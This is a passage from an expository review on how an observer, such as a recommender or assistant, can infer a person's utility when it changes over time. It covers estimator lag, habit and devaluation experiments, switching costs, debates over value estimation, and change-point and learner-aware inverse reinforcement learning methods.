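| Greedy (highest predicted rating) | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| No learning after the flip | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

When half the users flipped their preferences, PEARL beat greedy selection by 4.0 points (hundredths of the scale) and the best neural bandit baseline by 2.5. That baseline is PEARL without step 3, which restores uncertainty, so the 2.5 points are the gain from that step. The best sliding window reached only 0.560. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL did almost as well as greedy selection. When 75 percent of users flipped, a system that had stopped learning did worse than random choice.

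The evidence for selective forgetting is weaker than these gains suggest. The flip inverts everything a user likes, so it doesn't test users who change only one preference. The surprise condition in step 3 also matters little, since a version that restored uncertainty after every interaction scored 0.637. When 75 percent of users changed gradually over three passes, PEARL ended 3.6 points ahead of greedy selection but only 0.2 points ahead of the version without step 3.

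In theory, the gains should be larger when few features change. If preferences shift along 5 of 128 feature directions, forgetting everything equally adds about 25 times as much uncertainty as necessary. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also derive an upper limit on total regret that depends mainly on how many users change. For their experiment of about 50,000 interactions, the limit is about 161,000 units, ignoring constants. Each interaction can add at most one unit of regret, so the total could never exceed about 50,000, and the limit gives no information about how well PEARL performs there.

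The "one-interaction detection delay" applies only to the error tracker ε. The tracker is an adaptive estimator with an update rate of 0.7, so if errors jump to a higher level and stay there, it closes 70 percent of the gap after one interaction. It rises just as fast after a single erratic rating. The result assumes that every error after the change is large, and it does not include a false alarm rate. In practice, step 3 runs in about 40 percent of interactions, which is far too often to count as an alarm.

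The predicted ratings recover much more slowly, partly because the network can't change until the next retraining. With half the users flipped, PEARL's average rating was 0.544 after the first pass, 0.574 after the fifth and 0.641 after the tenth. A system that never learned stayed at 0.541, so about two thirds of the improvement over that baseline came after the fifth pass. After one pass, PEARL had no significant lead over greedy selection (p = 0.118). The ten passes total 36,560 interactions, or roughly 25 per user, but they repeat the same data, so new users might need more interactions.

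### The part of the lag that remains

An adjustable rate removes the delay that comes from averaging over too much old data. The next table shows how much this can help by comparing the best fixed rate with the rational estimator from the running example, which in effect adjusts its own rate. The comparison assumes that the rational estimator knows how often utility flips and that u is always +1 or −1.

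| Average choices between flips | Choices to close half the gap, best fixed rate | Choices to even odds, rational estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 17 |

Adjusting the rate doesn't make the estimate cross zero any sooner when flips are frequent. It shortens the lag more as flips become rarer, because the lag of the best fixed rate grows with the square root of the time between flips, while the rational estimator's lag grows only with the logarithm of that time. The remaining lag of 7 to 17 choices is the time needed to collect enough evidence that the Bs are more than a chance streak. An observer can shorten this wait by accepting more false alarms, but no rule for the update rate can make a single choice more informative.

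More informative observations can help. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study a model that infers a new person's rewards from a few of their choices without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer version can stay wrong about some people however many choices it sees, and show that adding response times solves this.

The model fails because it converts the average of the choices into a reward by a fixed linear rule. If that rule were calibrated on people with u = ±1, it would estimate a u of 3 as about 2. Under the logistic rule, an observer who sees enough choices can recover u exactly without response times. Response times reveal how strong a preference is, which could help an observer notice that it has weakened. But if they depend only on strength, they can't help the observer detect a flip from +1 to −1 sooner, because the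 preference is just as strong after the flip.

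## When people's behaviour trails their own utility

People can be slow to act on a change in their own utility. They may not have found out that they now like something less, they may be acting out of habit, or switching may be too difficult or expensive. Every estimator so far relies on the assumption that choices change as soon as utility does. Under that assumption, an observer who could see a person's chance of choosing A directly, without waiting for a run of choices, would never be late. If the person's choices lag, that observer would still infer the old utility.

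### Finding out what one likes

People often learn whether they like something by trying it. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) describes an experiment based on this idea. In it, 646 people recruited online shopped for bread and ten imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Bread was always available and was worth 65 points a unit. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but buyers at first saw only a guess, which could be off by up to 25 points for some people and up to 49 for others. Buying one unit of a fruit replaced the guess with the true value. Buyers could afford 3 or 6 units per round, and their points turned into real money.

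Most people stopped exploring before they had tried everything. Only 16 percent of those with 10 rounds and 50 percent of those with 20 tried every fruit. In the 20-round version, people learned about one new value per round in rounds 2 to 6, but only 0.08 per round in rounds 15 to 18. Three quarters of them tried nothing new in the last five rounds. By then their guesses about the fruits they hadn't tried were 15 points too low on average. Low guesses persist because people avoid the fruits they underrate, whereas they tend to buy the ones they overrate and so correct those guesses.

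About a third of the people with 20 rounds had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better. If they never buy anything that looks worse than bread, they will never find out. Delaney and colleagues calculated a figure of 12 percent for people who take full account of what a trial purchase could teach them.

The values in this experiment never changed, and a single unit revealed them completely, so the experiment measured whether people try things rather than how long they take to notice that their taste has changed. But the same asymmetry should apply after a change. In the running example, u could flip because the person has come to like A less or because they would now like B more. Someone who chooses A 73 percent of the time takes 1.4 choices on average to try A again, but 3.7 to try B. If u had been +3 before the change, they would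 choose B less than 5 percent of the time and take 21 choices on average to try it. Someone who never tries B never finds out that they would now like it more, and their choices look perfectly stable. Delaney and colleagues therefore argue that stable choices don't show that people know their own preferences.

Sometimes an animal has to taste a familiar food again before its behaviour changes. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and then received an injection that made them ill. The rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. According to the researchers, the illness had already linked the sugar water to sickness, but the rats had to experience the unpleasant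 taste to learn that they no longer wanted it.

Robert Rescorla questioned this account after finding that rats cut back without tasting the reward again. Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close an action is to the reward. They trained 16 rats to pull a chain and press a lever in sequence for sugar water, and varied the order between rats. Half were injected to make them ill straight after the session, and the other half six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar water. The next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first just as much. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second. How long an observer's estimate takes to catch up could therefore depend on which action they watch, even within a sequence that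 takes a few seconds.

### Habits that outlast their purpose

Psychologists use "habit" here to mean an action that a situation triggers whether or not the person still wants the result. In the standard test, experimenters reduce the value of a reward and then check whether the behaviour that used to earn it declines. The behaviour earns nothing during the check, so the animal or person can't learn from new results.

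In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then made some rats averse to the food from the lever and the others averse to the free food. The first group pressed less, so at this stage the rats' pressing depended on what the food was worth to them.

Adams later found that rats with much more training keep pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites many studies that replicated this result. It treats habit as a way of trading accuracy for speed, because repeating a practised response is quicker than working out what an action leads to and what that is currently worth. An overtrained rat can therefore be late to change its behaviour even though it has all the information it needs.

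The evidence that long training does the same to people is much weaker. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three days. They then let everyone eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five later experiments that failed to find an effect of the amount of training. In one, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals, with either 2 or 33 practice trials per signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and checked whether the students still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Two of the other experiments closely copied Tricomi's procedure. In the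 Dutch copy, with 51 participants, the one-day group pressed the keys about 2,100 times during training and the three-day group about 11,400 times. After participants ate their fill of one snack, pressing for it fell by 1.4 presses per second relative to the other snack in both groups.

de Wit and colleagues then gave the Dutch participants a faster test, in which each signal appeared for only 0.8 seconds, because time pressure should favour habits. Participants responded to 22 of the 27 signals for the snack they still wanted and to fewer than 3 of the 27 for the other one. Training again made no difference.

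Two further replications also found no effect of training length, but in both, most participants barely adjusted however long they had trained. The researchers concluded that one day of training was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect that many of these participants still wanted the food. They did not have to eat what they earned during the test, and they may have planned to eat it later.

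To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After one or three days of training, they told 107 students that one of the two would from then on reduce their earnings. Training length had no significant effect on how much the students adjusted. Two thirds adjusted strongly, and most of the others adjusted somewhat. The share who adjusted strongly was higher after three days (40 of 52 students) than after one (31 of 55), whereas a habit that grew with training would have lowered it.

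The students who rated the two rewards as more different after the announcement also tended to change their behaviour more, with a rank correlation of 0.32. In the two food studies, the corresponding correlations were 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, and the researchers hadn't planned the analyses, so a lingering desire for the food probably explains only some of the apparent habits. But from choices alone, an observer can't tell whether someone keeps choosing A out of habit or because their utility never changed.

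People usually seem to override their habits if they have time. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants had to switch between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practised more. Those with the most practice were more biased towards the more practised set when they answered within about half a second to a second. This bias had largely gone when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds. An observer who records response times might therefore learn more about a recent change in utility from slow choices than from quick ones.

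Laboratory training may also be too short or too concentrated to form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) notes that everyday habits take weeks to months to form and that spreading out the practice helps. It reports a method that produces habits in people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) attributes the problem more to the tests. It used a different standard test, which weakens the link between the action and the reward instead of making the reward less valuable. This test also detected no habits after three days of training. The paper cites earlier work in which extending training from a few days to several weeks made little difference, but acknowledges that people may vary widely in how much practice they need.

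The animal studies therefore show that behaviour can continue after its result loses value, but the human studies don't establish how many choices people typically make before their habits catch up. The human studies also test a special case, because the researchers usually announce the change or make it obvious. Someone who gradually loses interest in a weekly magazine gets no prompt like that to reconsider.

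### The cost of switching

A person can know what they want and still be slow to act on it. Someone who now prefers another bank has to move their salary, rent and a dozen subscriptions before they benefit.

Suppose a person follows the logistic rule but loses c units of utility whenever they choose a different option from last time. After an A, the chance of another A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + c))). After a B, the chance of an A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − c))). When u flips, the average chance of choosing A moves gradually to its new level, with each choice multiplying the remaining gap by the difference between these two probabilities.

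For c = 4, the probabilities after the flip are 0.953 and 0.007, so 94.6 percent of the gap remains after each choice. The half-time is about 12 choices, compared with about 2 for c = 2 and 91 for c = 6. Once the cost is fairly large, each additional unit makes the half-time almost three times as long. An observer who doesn't know about the cost also overestimates the strength of the preference. With c = 4, the person chooses A 88 percent of the time before the flip, so an observer using the ordinary logistic rule would estimate u at about 2 instead of 1.

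The person in this model considers only the next choice. A person who looked further ahead would switch sooner, because four choices that each gain 1 unit make up for the 4 units lost by switching.

Shoppers can change brands slowly even though picking up a different jar takes almost no effort. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) combined American households' purchases of packaged goods with information on where the shoppers had lived. They compared people who had moved between states with lifelong residents of the old or new state. About 60 percent of the gap between the two states' brand purchases closed as soon as someone moved. Half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years to close, and a measurable difference remained after 50.

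Suppose 60 percent of shoppers in one state buy brand A, and 20 percent in another. If someone moved from the first state to the second, their chance of buying A would drop from 60 to 36 percent at once, then take more than 20 years to fall to 28 percent. The estimates over long periods come from comparing people who moved at different times, since nobody followed the same shoppers for 50 years.

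The immediate part reflects things that change with the shop, such as prices, advertising and the brands in stock. Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute the slow part to brand preferences formed through past experience, which they estimate explain 40 percent of the geographic variation in market shares. The data show how slowly people switch, but they don't establish that switching costs are the reason. Some migrants may never have tried the local brand, and some may buy the old one out of habit. Others may prefer the old brand because they grew up with it, in which case their behaviour doesn't trail their utility.

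### Did the utility change, or the person's estimate of it?

That last possibility leads to a dispute about what changes when people start to choose differently. The AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell think people estimate their own values much as they estimate facts about the world. On this view, pleasure and disgust are evidence about a person's values, and the person can discount evidence that has another explanation. Someone disgusted by the thought of eating ant larvae might attribute the disgust to a built-in aversion to insects, and so treat it as weak evidence of whether they would value the dish.

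Wentworth accepts that underlying values sometimes change but thinks that most apparent changes are changes in people's estimates of their own values. If so, people who reject something they used to pursue have usually realised that they never really valued it. Wentworth concedes that this is hard to check by asking people, because most don't keep track of the difference.

Critics reply that the values themselves change. Someone who tries a dish and finds it disappointing has learned about the dish, not about their values. An adult embarrassed by their teenage ideals has become a different person, so we don't need to assume that a hidden value stayed the same throughout. Another critic objects that learning implies a fact to converge on, and there may be no such fact about a person's values.

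Wentworth answers that the claim is about how the brain models the situation, and that whether anything real fits the model is a separate question. Wentworth compares values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple doesn't exist, but viewers can still make predictions about it and can tell a different apple from a broken screen. One critic finds the comparison helpful but thinks it counts against Wentworth's view, because without a real apple, nothing settles whether a blank patch on the screen is a fault or part of the picture. Similarly, if someone gets no joy from singing while they are ill, we could conclude either that the illness distorts the evidence or that they value singing only when they are well.

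Choices alone can't decide between these views. Suppose a person chooses A 73 percent of the time for 100 choices and then switches to choosing B 73 percent of the time. u may have flipped from +1 to −1, or it may have been −1 all along and the person took 100 choices to realise it. Both accounts predict the same next choice, but they differ on whether the person was mistaken during the first 100. If so, they picked A about 46 more times than they would have if they had known their own utility, and lost about 46 units. If their utility changed, they lost nothing.

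The two views also give the observer different targets. If people estimate their own values, the target is the underlying value. Their behaviour reveals only their current estimate, so an observer who copies it perfectly also copies its mistakes. The observer might even learn the underlying value before the person does, for instance by using the finding that people underrate what they haven't tried. If the values themselves change, the target is the person's current utility. The old choices were right when the person made them, and there is no deeper value that could justify overriding the current utility. An assistant that changes what the person experiences would then also change the target.

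The experiments include clear cases of both changed estimates and changed utilities. Delaney and colleagues fixed the values in advance, so every change of mind in their study was a change in an estimate. The rats' illness, by contrast, made the food worse for them. We can't tell from either result which kind of change is more common in everyday life, so Wentworth's claim about most changes remains a conjecture. Whichever is more common, habits and switching costs can keep people from acting on a change that they fully recognise.

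### How the delays add up

Whatever its cause, the person's delay comes on top of the observer's. Suppose that after u flips, each choice closes a fraction a of the remaining gap between the person's old chance of choosing A and the new one. Before choice number n + 1, the fraction (1 − a)ⁿ of that gap is left. The adaptive estimator follows this moving chance instead of the final one. If G(n) is the fraction of the observer's own gap that remains after n choices, its average path is

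G(n+1) = (1 − α) × G(n) + α × (1 − a)ⁿ

A convenient measure here is the mean delay, which we get by adding up the fractions of the gap that remain after 0, 1, 2 and so on choices. If behaviour changed at once, the sum would be 1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …, which is 1/α. For the two stages together, let S be the sum of all the G(n). Adding up the equation for every n gives

S − 1 = (1 − α) × S + α/a

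and therefore S = 1/a + 1/α. The mean delays simply add. They add even if the person doesn't adjust by a constant fraction, as long as 1/a is replaced by the person's actual mean delay.

With a and α both at 0.1, the mean delay is 20 choices instead of 10. The remaining gap is (1 − α)ⁿ + nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls below one half after 17 choices, compared with 7 for the observer's delay alone. That is more than the sum of the two separate half-times, which is 14. During the first few choices the person's behaviour has hardly changed, so the observer has almost nothing to follow. After five choices the estimate has closed 8 percent of the gap, whereas it would have closed 41 percent if behaviour had changed at once.

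| Person's rate a | Observer's rate α | Choices to close half the gap | Mean delay in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at once | 0.1 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.1 | Perfect reader | 7 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 46 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 38 | 53 |
| 0.02 | Perfect reader | 35 | 50 |

A higher update rate adds the usual amount of noise but can't remove the person's part of the delay. For a person with a = 0.02, raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 shortens the half-time only from 46 to 38 choices. The migrants are an extreme case, because a half-time of 20 years implies a mean delay of about 29 years for the slow part of the gap. If they shop once a week, an observer with α = 0.1 adds 10 weeks to that delay.

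The delays also add up while utility drifts. If u falls by 0.01 per choice, an observer with α = 0.1 has a steady error of about 0.1 when the person's behaviour keeps up with their utility, and about 0.2 when their behaviour also adjusts at a rate of 0.1.

Adjusting faster wouldn't necessarily make a person better off, because they might give up a favourite restaurant after one bad meal. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) finds a similar tradeoff between speed and accuracy in a model of how utility itself adapts to new circumstances.

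Rational estimators also lag if they assume that choices reflect current utility. With a = 0.1, the person remains more likely to choose A than B for the first seven choices after the flip. On average, those choices count as evidence that nothing has changed, so an observer who applies Bayes' rule holds on to the old utility even though it is already wrong.

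## Inferring a changed utility from behaviour that is still adjusting

An observer who assumes that utility never changes can average someone's old and new preferences into one that the person never had. Suppose the observer in the running example has recorded 100 choices from before the flip and 50 from after it. On average, the person would choose A 73 times before the flip and 13 or 14 times after it, or about 58 percent of the time overall. Under the logistic rule, this gives a u of about 0.31, a weak preference for A, even though the person clearly preferred A before the flip and prefers B just as clearly now.

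The estimate also looks more reliable than it is. Its standard error, calculated as if u were constant, is about 0.17, so the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 0.63. That interval excludes both +1 and −1, the only values u ever had.

The observer can detect the mistake from the order of the choices. If the observer allows u to change after choice 100, the record becomes about 3 million times as probable as under a single fixed u. The change could have come at any of 149 points in the record, so the observer should divide by 149, which leaves a factor of about 19,000.

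Old behaviour can do worse than dilute the new evidence. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of AI systems that adapt to examples in their input, warns that the best behaviour from before a change of reward can be misleading afterwards. The risk is greatest for systems trained to imitate whatever earned the most reward in the past.

### Rival explanations for a shift in choices

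An observer who notices a shift in someone's choices still has to explain it. Suppose someone who used to pick the fish over the soup 73 percent of the time now picks it 55 percent of the time. Under the logistic rule, u seems to have fallen from 1 to 0.2. The following explanations all predict exactly the same choices.

| What changed | Why u appears to be 0.2 | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
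| Utility: the person likes fish less | The true difference is now 0.2 | Treat the dishes as nearly equal |
| Beliefs: the person thinks one fish in five is stale, and stale fish is 3 units worse than soup | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2 | Check whether the fish is stale |
| Noise: the person chooses more carelessly, so β falls from 1 to 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | Keep ordering fish |
| Options: fish now costs more, by an amount worth 0.8 units to the person | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | Expect the old choices to return if the price falls |

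Watching more of the same choices wouldn't help. The observer needs other evidence, such as the price list or the person's choices between other dishes. If the person had stopped paying attention, those other choices would become more erratic too. Only a larger shift in the share of fish would rule out carelessness as the sole cause. Carelessness moves that share towards 50 percent but never below it, so it can't explain a fall from 73 to 27 percent.

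The right explanation of someone's behaviour matters most when circumstances change again. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars are among the highest in the world. The model estimates buyers' preferences under those taxes, then predicts what they would do under different ones. An observer who mistook the effect of the tax for a dislike of new cars would get those predictions wrong.

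One response is to infer beliefs and biases together with preferences, as in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). In that paper's experiment, people shown the same choices as the model also attributed some of them to systematic errors rather than preferences. But the observer then has more unknowns to estimate from the same choices. Habits and switching costs make this harder because they can hide a change in utility that has already happened.

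### Locating changes in a record

The observer can split the record where behaviour seems to change and infer a separate utility for each segment. Such a method takes the situations a person faced, the actions they chose and the number of segments. It returns the date of each change and a utility for each segment, but not the reason for any change.

Splitting also leaves less data for each estimate. In the running example, the 50 choices after the flip give an estimate of u with a standard error of about 0.32. With only the first 10, the standard error is 0.71, so a u of −1 is hard to distinguish from a weak preference for A.

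In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) tested segmentation on simulated agents that match donated livers to patients. One agent gave eight medical features equal weight at first and then suddenly switched to the correct weights. When its behaviour was split into five segments at detected change points, the average error in the estimated weights was 0.294, and with ten segments it was 0.374. A method that assumed one fixed set of weights did better, with an error of 0.262. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that segmentation did worse because each segment had too little data and because it ignored similarities between neighbouring segments. The agent changed only once, so two segments might have worked better.

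Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the explanation with the fewest reward switches instead of fixing the number in advance. Their algorithm takes a model of the environment and the agent's choice probabilities at every step. It works backwards from the last step, extending an interval for as long as a single reward can explain the choices in it, then marks a switch and starts a new interval. They prove that the result has the fewest possible switches.

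That still doesn't identify the true reward, because infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone who walks from one place to another may like the destination or dislike the starting point. Favouring explanations with few switches narrows the possibilities, but this relies on an assumption about how people change rather than on the data.

The algorithm also needs a lot of data when it has to estimate the choice probabilities. Shehab and colleagues simulated an agent on a 5-by-5 grid whose reward switched five times in 50 steps. With 8 million recorded runs, the algorithm found all five switches. With 1 million it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. It never found too many, so too little data made the agent look more stable than it was. The changes in reward were fairly small, and a flip from +1 to −1 would be easier to find. But every run switched at the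 same steps, whereas a person goes through a particular change only once.

Other methods model the agent as moving back and forth between a few goals. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network to estimate from the history so far how likely each goal is to be active at each step. Because the network has a memory, it can represent influences that build up, such as thirst or frustration. The method takes complete recordings, a model of the environment and the number of goals, which the analyst chooses. It returns a reward map for each goal and the probable times of the switches.

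Sheng and colleagues applied it to ten thirsty mice that explored a dark maze for seven hours. They set the number of goals to three and recovered reward maps that they interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring. The method predicted unseen behaviour better than an earlier one that uses a short, fixed stretch of history. But a mouse that goes home after a drink will want water again later, so a switch between goals needn't be a lasting change in utility.

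These methods analyse a finished record, which makes it easier to date a change. In the running example, if an observer knows that u is always +1 or −1 and has a long record of choices from before and after the flip, the most probable date for the flip is only about 3 choices off on average. This accuracy depends on choices made after the flip, so it doesn't help an observer who has to react at the time. The constant-step algorithm that Krishnamurthy analyses runs in real time, but it tracks the reward as it jumps and doesn't estimate when the jumps happened.

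### Modelling the person as a learner

After someone's utility changes, their behaviour may for a while fit neither the old utility nor the new one. An observer who assumes the behaviour has already settled will misread it, but one who models how the person learns can sometimes get extra information from it.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of a person who can take two actions without knowing what either one does. One usually produces an apple and the other usually produces a banana. The person's first action reveals nothing about their taste. If it produces an apple, they probably prefer apples if they then tend to repeat the action, and bananas if they tend to switch.

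This works even if each action produces each fruit half the time. Someone who knew the odds would have no reason to favour either action, so their choices would reveal nothing about their taste. The learner still reacts to the fruit they just received, and how they react shows which fruit they prefer.

To use such reactions, the observer needs to know what the person experienced and how they learn from it. The method takes in the actions and outcomes, a list of candidate utilities and an assumed learning rule, and returns a probability for each candidate.

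Giles and Chan tested the effect of wrong assumptions in a simulated grid with 25 candidate rewards, each starting at a probability of 4 percent. An observer who mistook a learner for someone with settled behaviour gave the true reward a probability of barely more than 4 percent after 181 runs. Mistakes about the exact learning rule mattered less. One parameter of the rule, between 0 and 1, controls how the learner credits earlier actions for later rewards. When its true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent.

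The false assumption did the most damage in the earliest runs, when the learner's behaviour was changing most. Giles and Chan take this as a reason to let people practise before researchers collect data from them. After a change in utility, an observer could wait until the person's behaviour settles, but waiting adds to the lag. All the learners in the study were simulated and had fixed rewards, so it is unclear how well the method would work for real people whose utility changes.

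In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) infer an agent's reward from how its behaviour changes. They assume that the agent improves by small gradient steps of a known size, so each change in behaviour depends on the reward the agent has just received. An observer sees every situation and action but not the agent's internal settings. The observer groups neighbouring runs into bundles, estimates the agent's behaviour in each bundle and fits a reward function to the differences between bundles.

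A larger bundle contains more data but mixes older and newer behaviour, as a longer sliding window does. The method's error bound implies that, when behaviour changes slowly, the best bundle size is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the speed of change. If behaviour changes four times as fast, the best bundle is about half as large. The method isn't suited to an agent that changes abruptly or learns in some other way.

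Hüyük and colleagues estimate what the agent believed at each step about the value of different features, using the situations and actions but not the rewards the agent received. One version of their method also estimates the true reward and assumes that the agent learns by Bayes' rule. The other assumes only that beliefs change smoothly. In the test with a sudden switch, the smooth version had an error of 0.150 and the Bayesian version 0.234, both lower than the error from segmentation. Assuming smooth change can therefore work even for a jump, at least when the observer has the complete record.

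They also analysed real American liver allocations. The inferred importance of two blood measurements, creatinine and INR, rose during the 2000s, fell towards the end of the decade and rose again after 2015. These changes match the history of MELD, a scoring system for liver disease that gives both measurements a lot of weight. MELD was introduced into American transplant policy in 2002, doctors later made more and more exceptions to it, and the exceptions were capped in 2015. The method was given no information about these events.

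The agreement is impressive, but it doesn't show that doctors' values or even their beliefs changed. The doctors may only have followed new rules, which would be a change in their options. Bilirubin is also part of the score, yet its inferred importance didn't rise until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest clinical reasons for this, and stress that their method describes how someone effectively behaves, not what they intend.

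### What a learner's actions can reveal

An observer rarely knows exactly how someone learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what the observer can still infer. In the paper's set-up, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that only the learner sees. The observer sees the actions and keeps estimating the reward of each one. The true rewards never change.

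They consider two kinds of learner:

- A **no-regret learner** eventually makes few costly mistakes. Over T steps, this learner earns at most f(T) less than the best single action would have earned, where f(T) grows more slowly than T.
- A **Boltzmann learner** follows the logistic choice rule but uses current estimates of the rewards instead of the true values. The estimates improve, so their total error grows more slowly than T, but the choices stay noisy.

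For a no-regret learner, the observer can find good actions just by assuming that the learner's last action was the best one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an assistant acts on this assumption. Its first action is a guess, which loses at most 1. After that, it always repeats the learner's previous action and so loses exactly what the learner lost one step earlier. Its total loss is therefore at most

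1 + f(T)

If f(T) is √T, the learner loses at most 100 over 10,000 steps, and the assistant loses at most 101. When the best action depends on the situation, the assistant can copy what the learner last did in the same situation. The assistant then loses at most f(T) plus the number of situations.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that an observer who knows only that the learner has low regret can learn which action the learner prefers, but not by how much. Suppose the learner always chooses A. This is optimal if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, but also if both are worth ½. The observer sees the same actions in both cases, so any estimate must be substantially wrong in at least one of them. More data can't help, and the total error grows in proportion to T. An assistant that knows only which dish someone prefers can order their lunch, but it can't decide whether that dish is worth a higher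 price.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more, because how often it makes less preferred choices depends on how strong the preference is. The observer can estimate the utility by calculating how often each action has occurred so far and inverting the logistic rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this estimate shrinks towards zero with high probability, provided that no action becomes too rare. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor.

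These results don't cover sudden changes in reward. We can extend the argument for copying to cover them, but the extension is an inference from the proof, not a result in the paper. If the rewards change k times, each change makes the copied action out of date for one step, which adds at most 1 to the assistant's loss. The assistant therefore loses at most 1 + k more than the learner, if we measure the learner's loss against the best action at each moment.

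The no-regret condition no longer keeps the learner's loss small once the utility changes. Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit for 5,000 steps and then worse by 1 unit for another 5,000. A learner who always chooses A earns as much as the best single action, and so has no regret in the original sense, but loses 5,000 units after the change compared with switching to B. An assistant that copies this learner has the same loss.

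Copying also works badly for the person in the running example, who never stops choosing the worse option 27 percent of the time. It amounts to an update rate of 1 and would lose the person about 27 units per 100 choices. With α = 0.1, they would lose only about 1 unit per 100 choices, plus 7 after each flip. The averaging method for Boltzmann learners has the opposite problem because it gives all past choices equal weight, so after a flip it would produce the same misleading mixture as in the pooling example.

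Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, study a recommender system whose user is still finding out what they like. The system offers two items at a time, and its only feedback is which one the user picks. The user's true preferences are fixed, but the user can estimate them accurately only for items similar to those they have tried. The user's mistakes therefore depend on what they have tried before, and don't average out as random noise would. As with the imaginary fruits, users may never try an item they underrate.

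Yao and colleagues design an algorithm for the system whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as

T^(½ + γ)

where γ is between 0 and ½, and is larger if the user learns more slowly or explores more erratically. Ignoring constants, the regret over 10,000 rounds is about 100 for γ near 0, 1,000 for γ = 0.25 and close to 10,000 as γ approaches ½. At ½, the user may never learn what they like, and then the system can't learn it either.

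### Moral judgements that change between sessions

Keswani and colleagues faced the problem of rival explanations in their kidney study, where participants changed 6 to 20 percent of their answers to repeated questions. They recruited 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed every attention check. Of those 1,227, 404 completed at least three of the five planned sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients who could differ in eight ways, including years of life gained, number of dependent children and record of violent crime.

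The six repeated comparisons varied in difficulty. In the easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, four favoured each patient. The researchers shuffled the features and the patients' positions to keep participants from remembering their answers.

Keswani and colleagues then grouped participants by how consistently they answered the repeated comparisons and by how closely the models fitted to their different sessions agreed. Of the 404 participants, 147 were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both and 104 were stable on only one. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers erred 16 percentage points more often for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model was less accurate for every group.

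Inconsistent answers are hard to predict whatever causes them, so this gap doesn't show that anyone's values changed. Better evidence comes from models trained on one session and tested on later ones. For the people who were unstable on both measures, the models made more errors as more questions passed since training. The trend was significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other (p = 0.06). A constant rate of careless answers would produce many errors but not this trend, though growing fatigue could produce it.

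Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow legitimate changes in people's preferences, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore changes caused by inattention or tiredness. They use two attention checks per session to remove people who aren't reading the questions. But someone can pass both checks and still answer other questions carelessly.

Participants who answered the repeated comparisons consistently tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and taking a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide. Participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable kept using many features but changed the weights they gave them. They also answered faster than participants whose answers varied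 but whose fitted models stayed similar, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they deliberated less.

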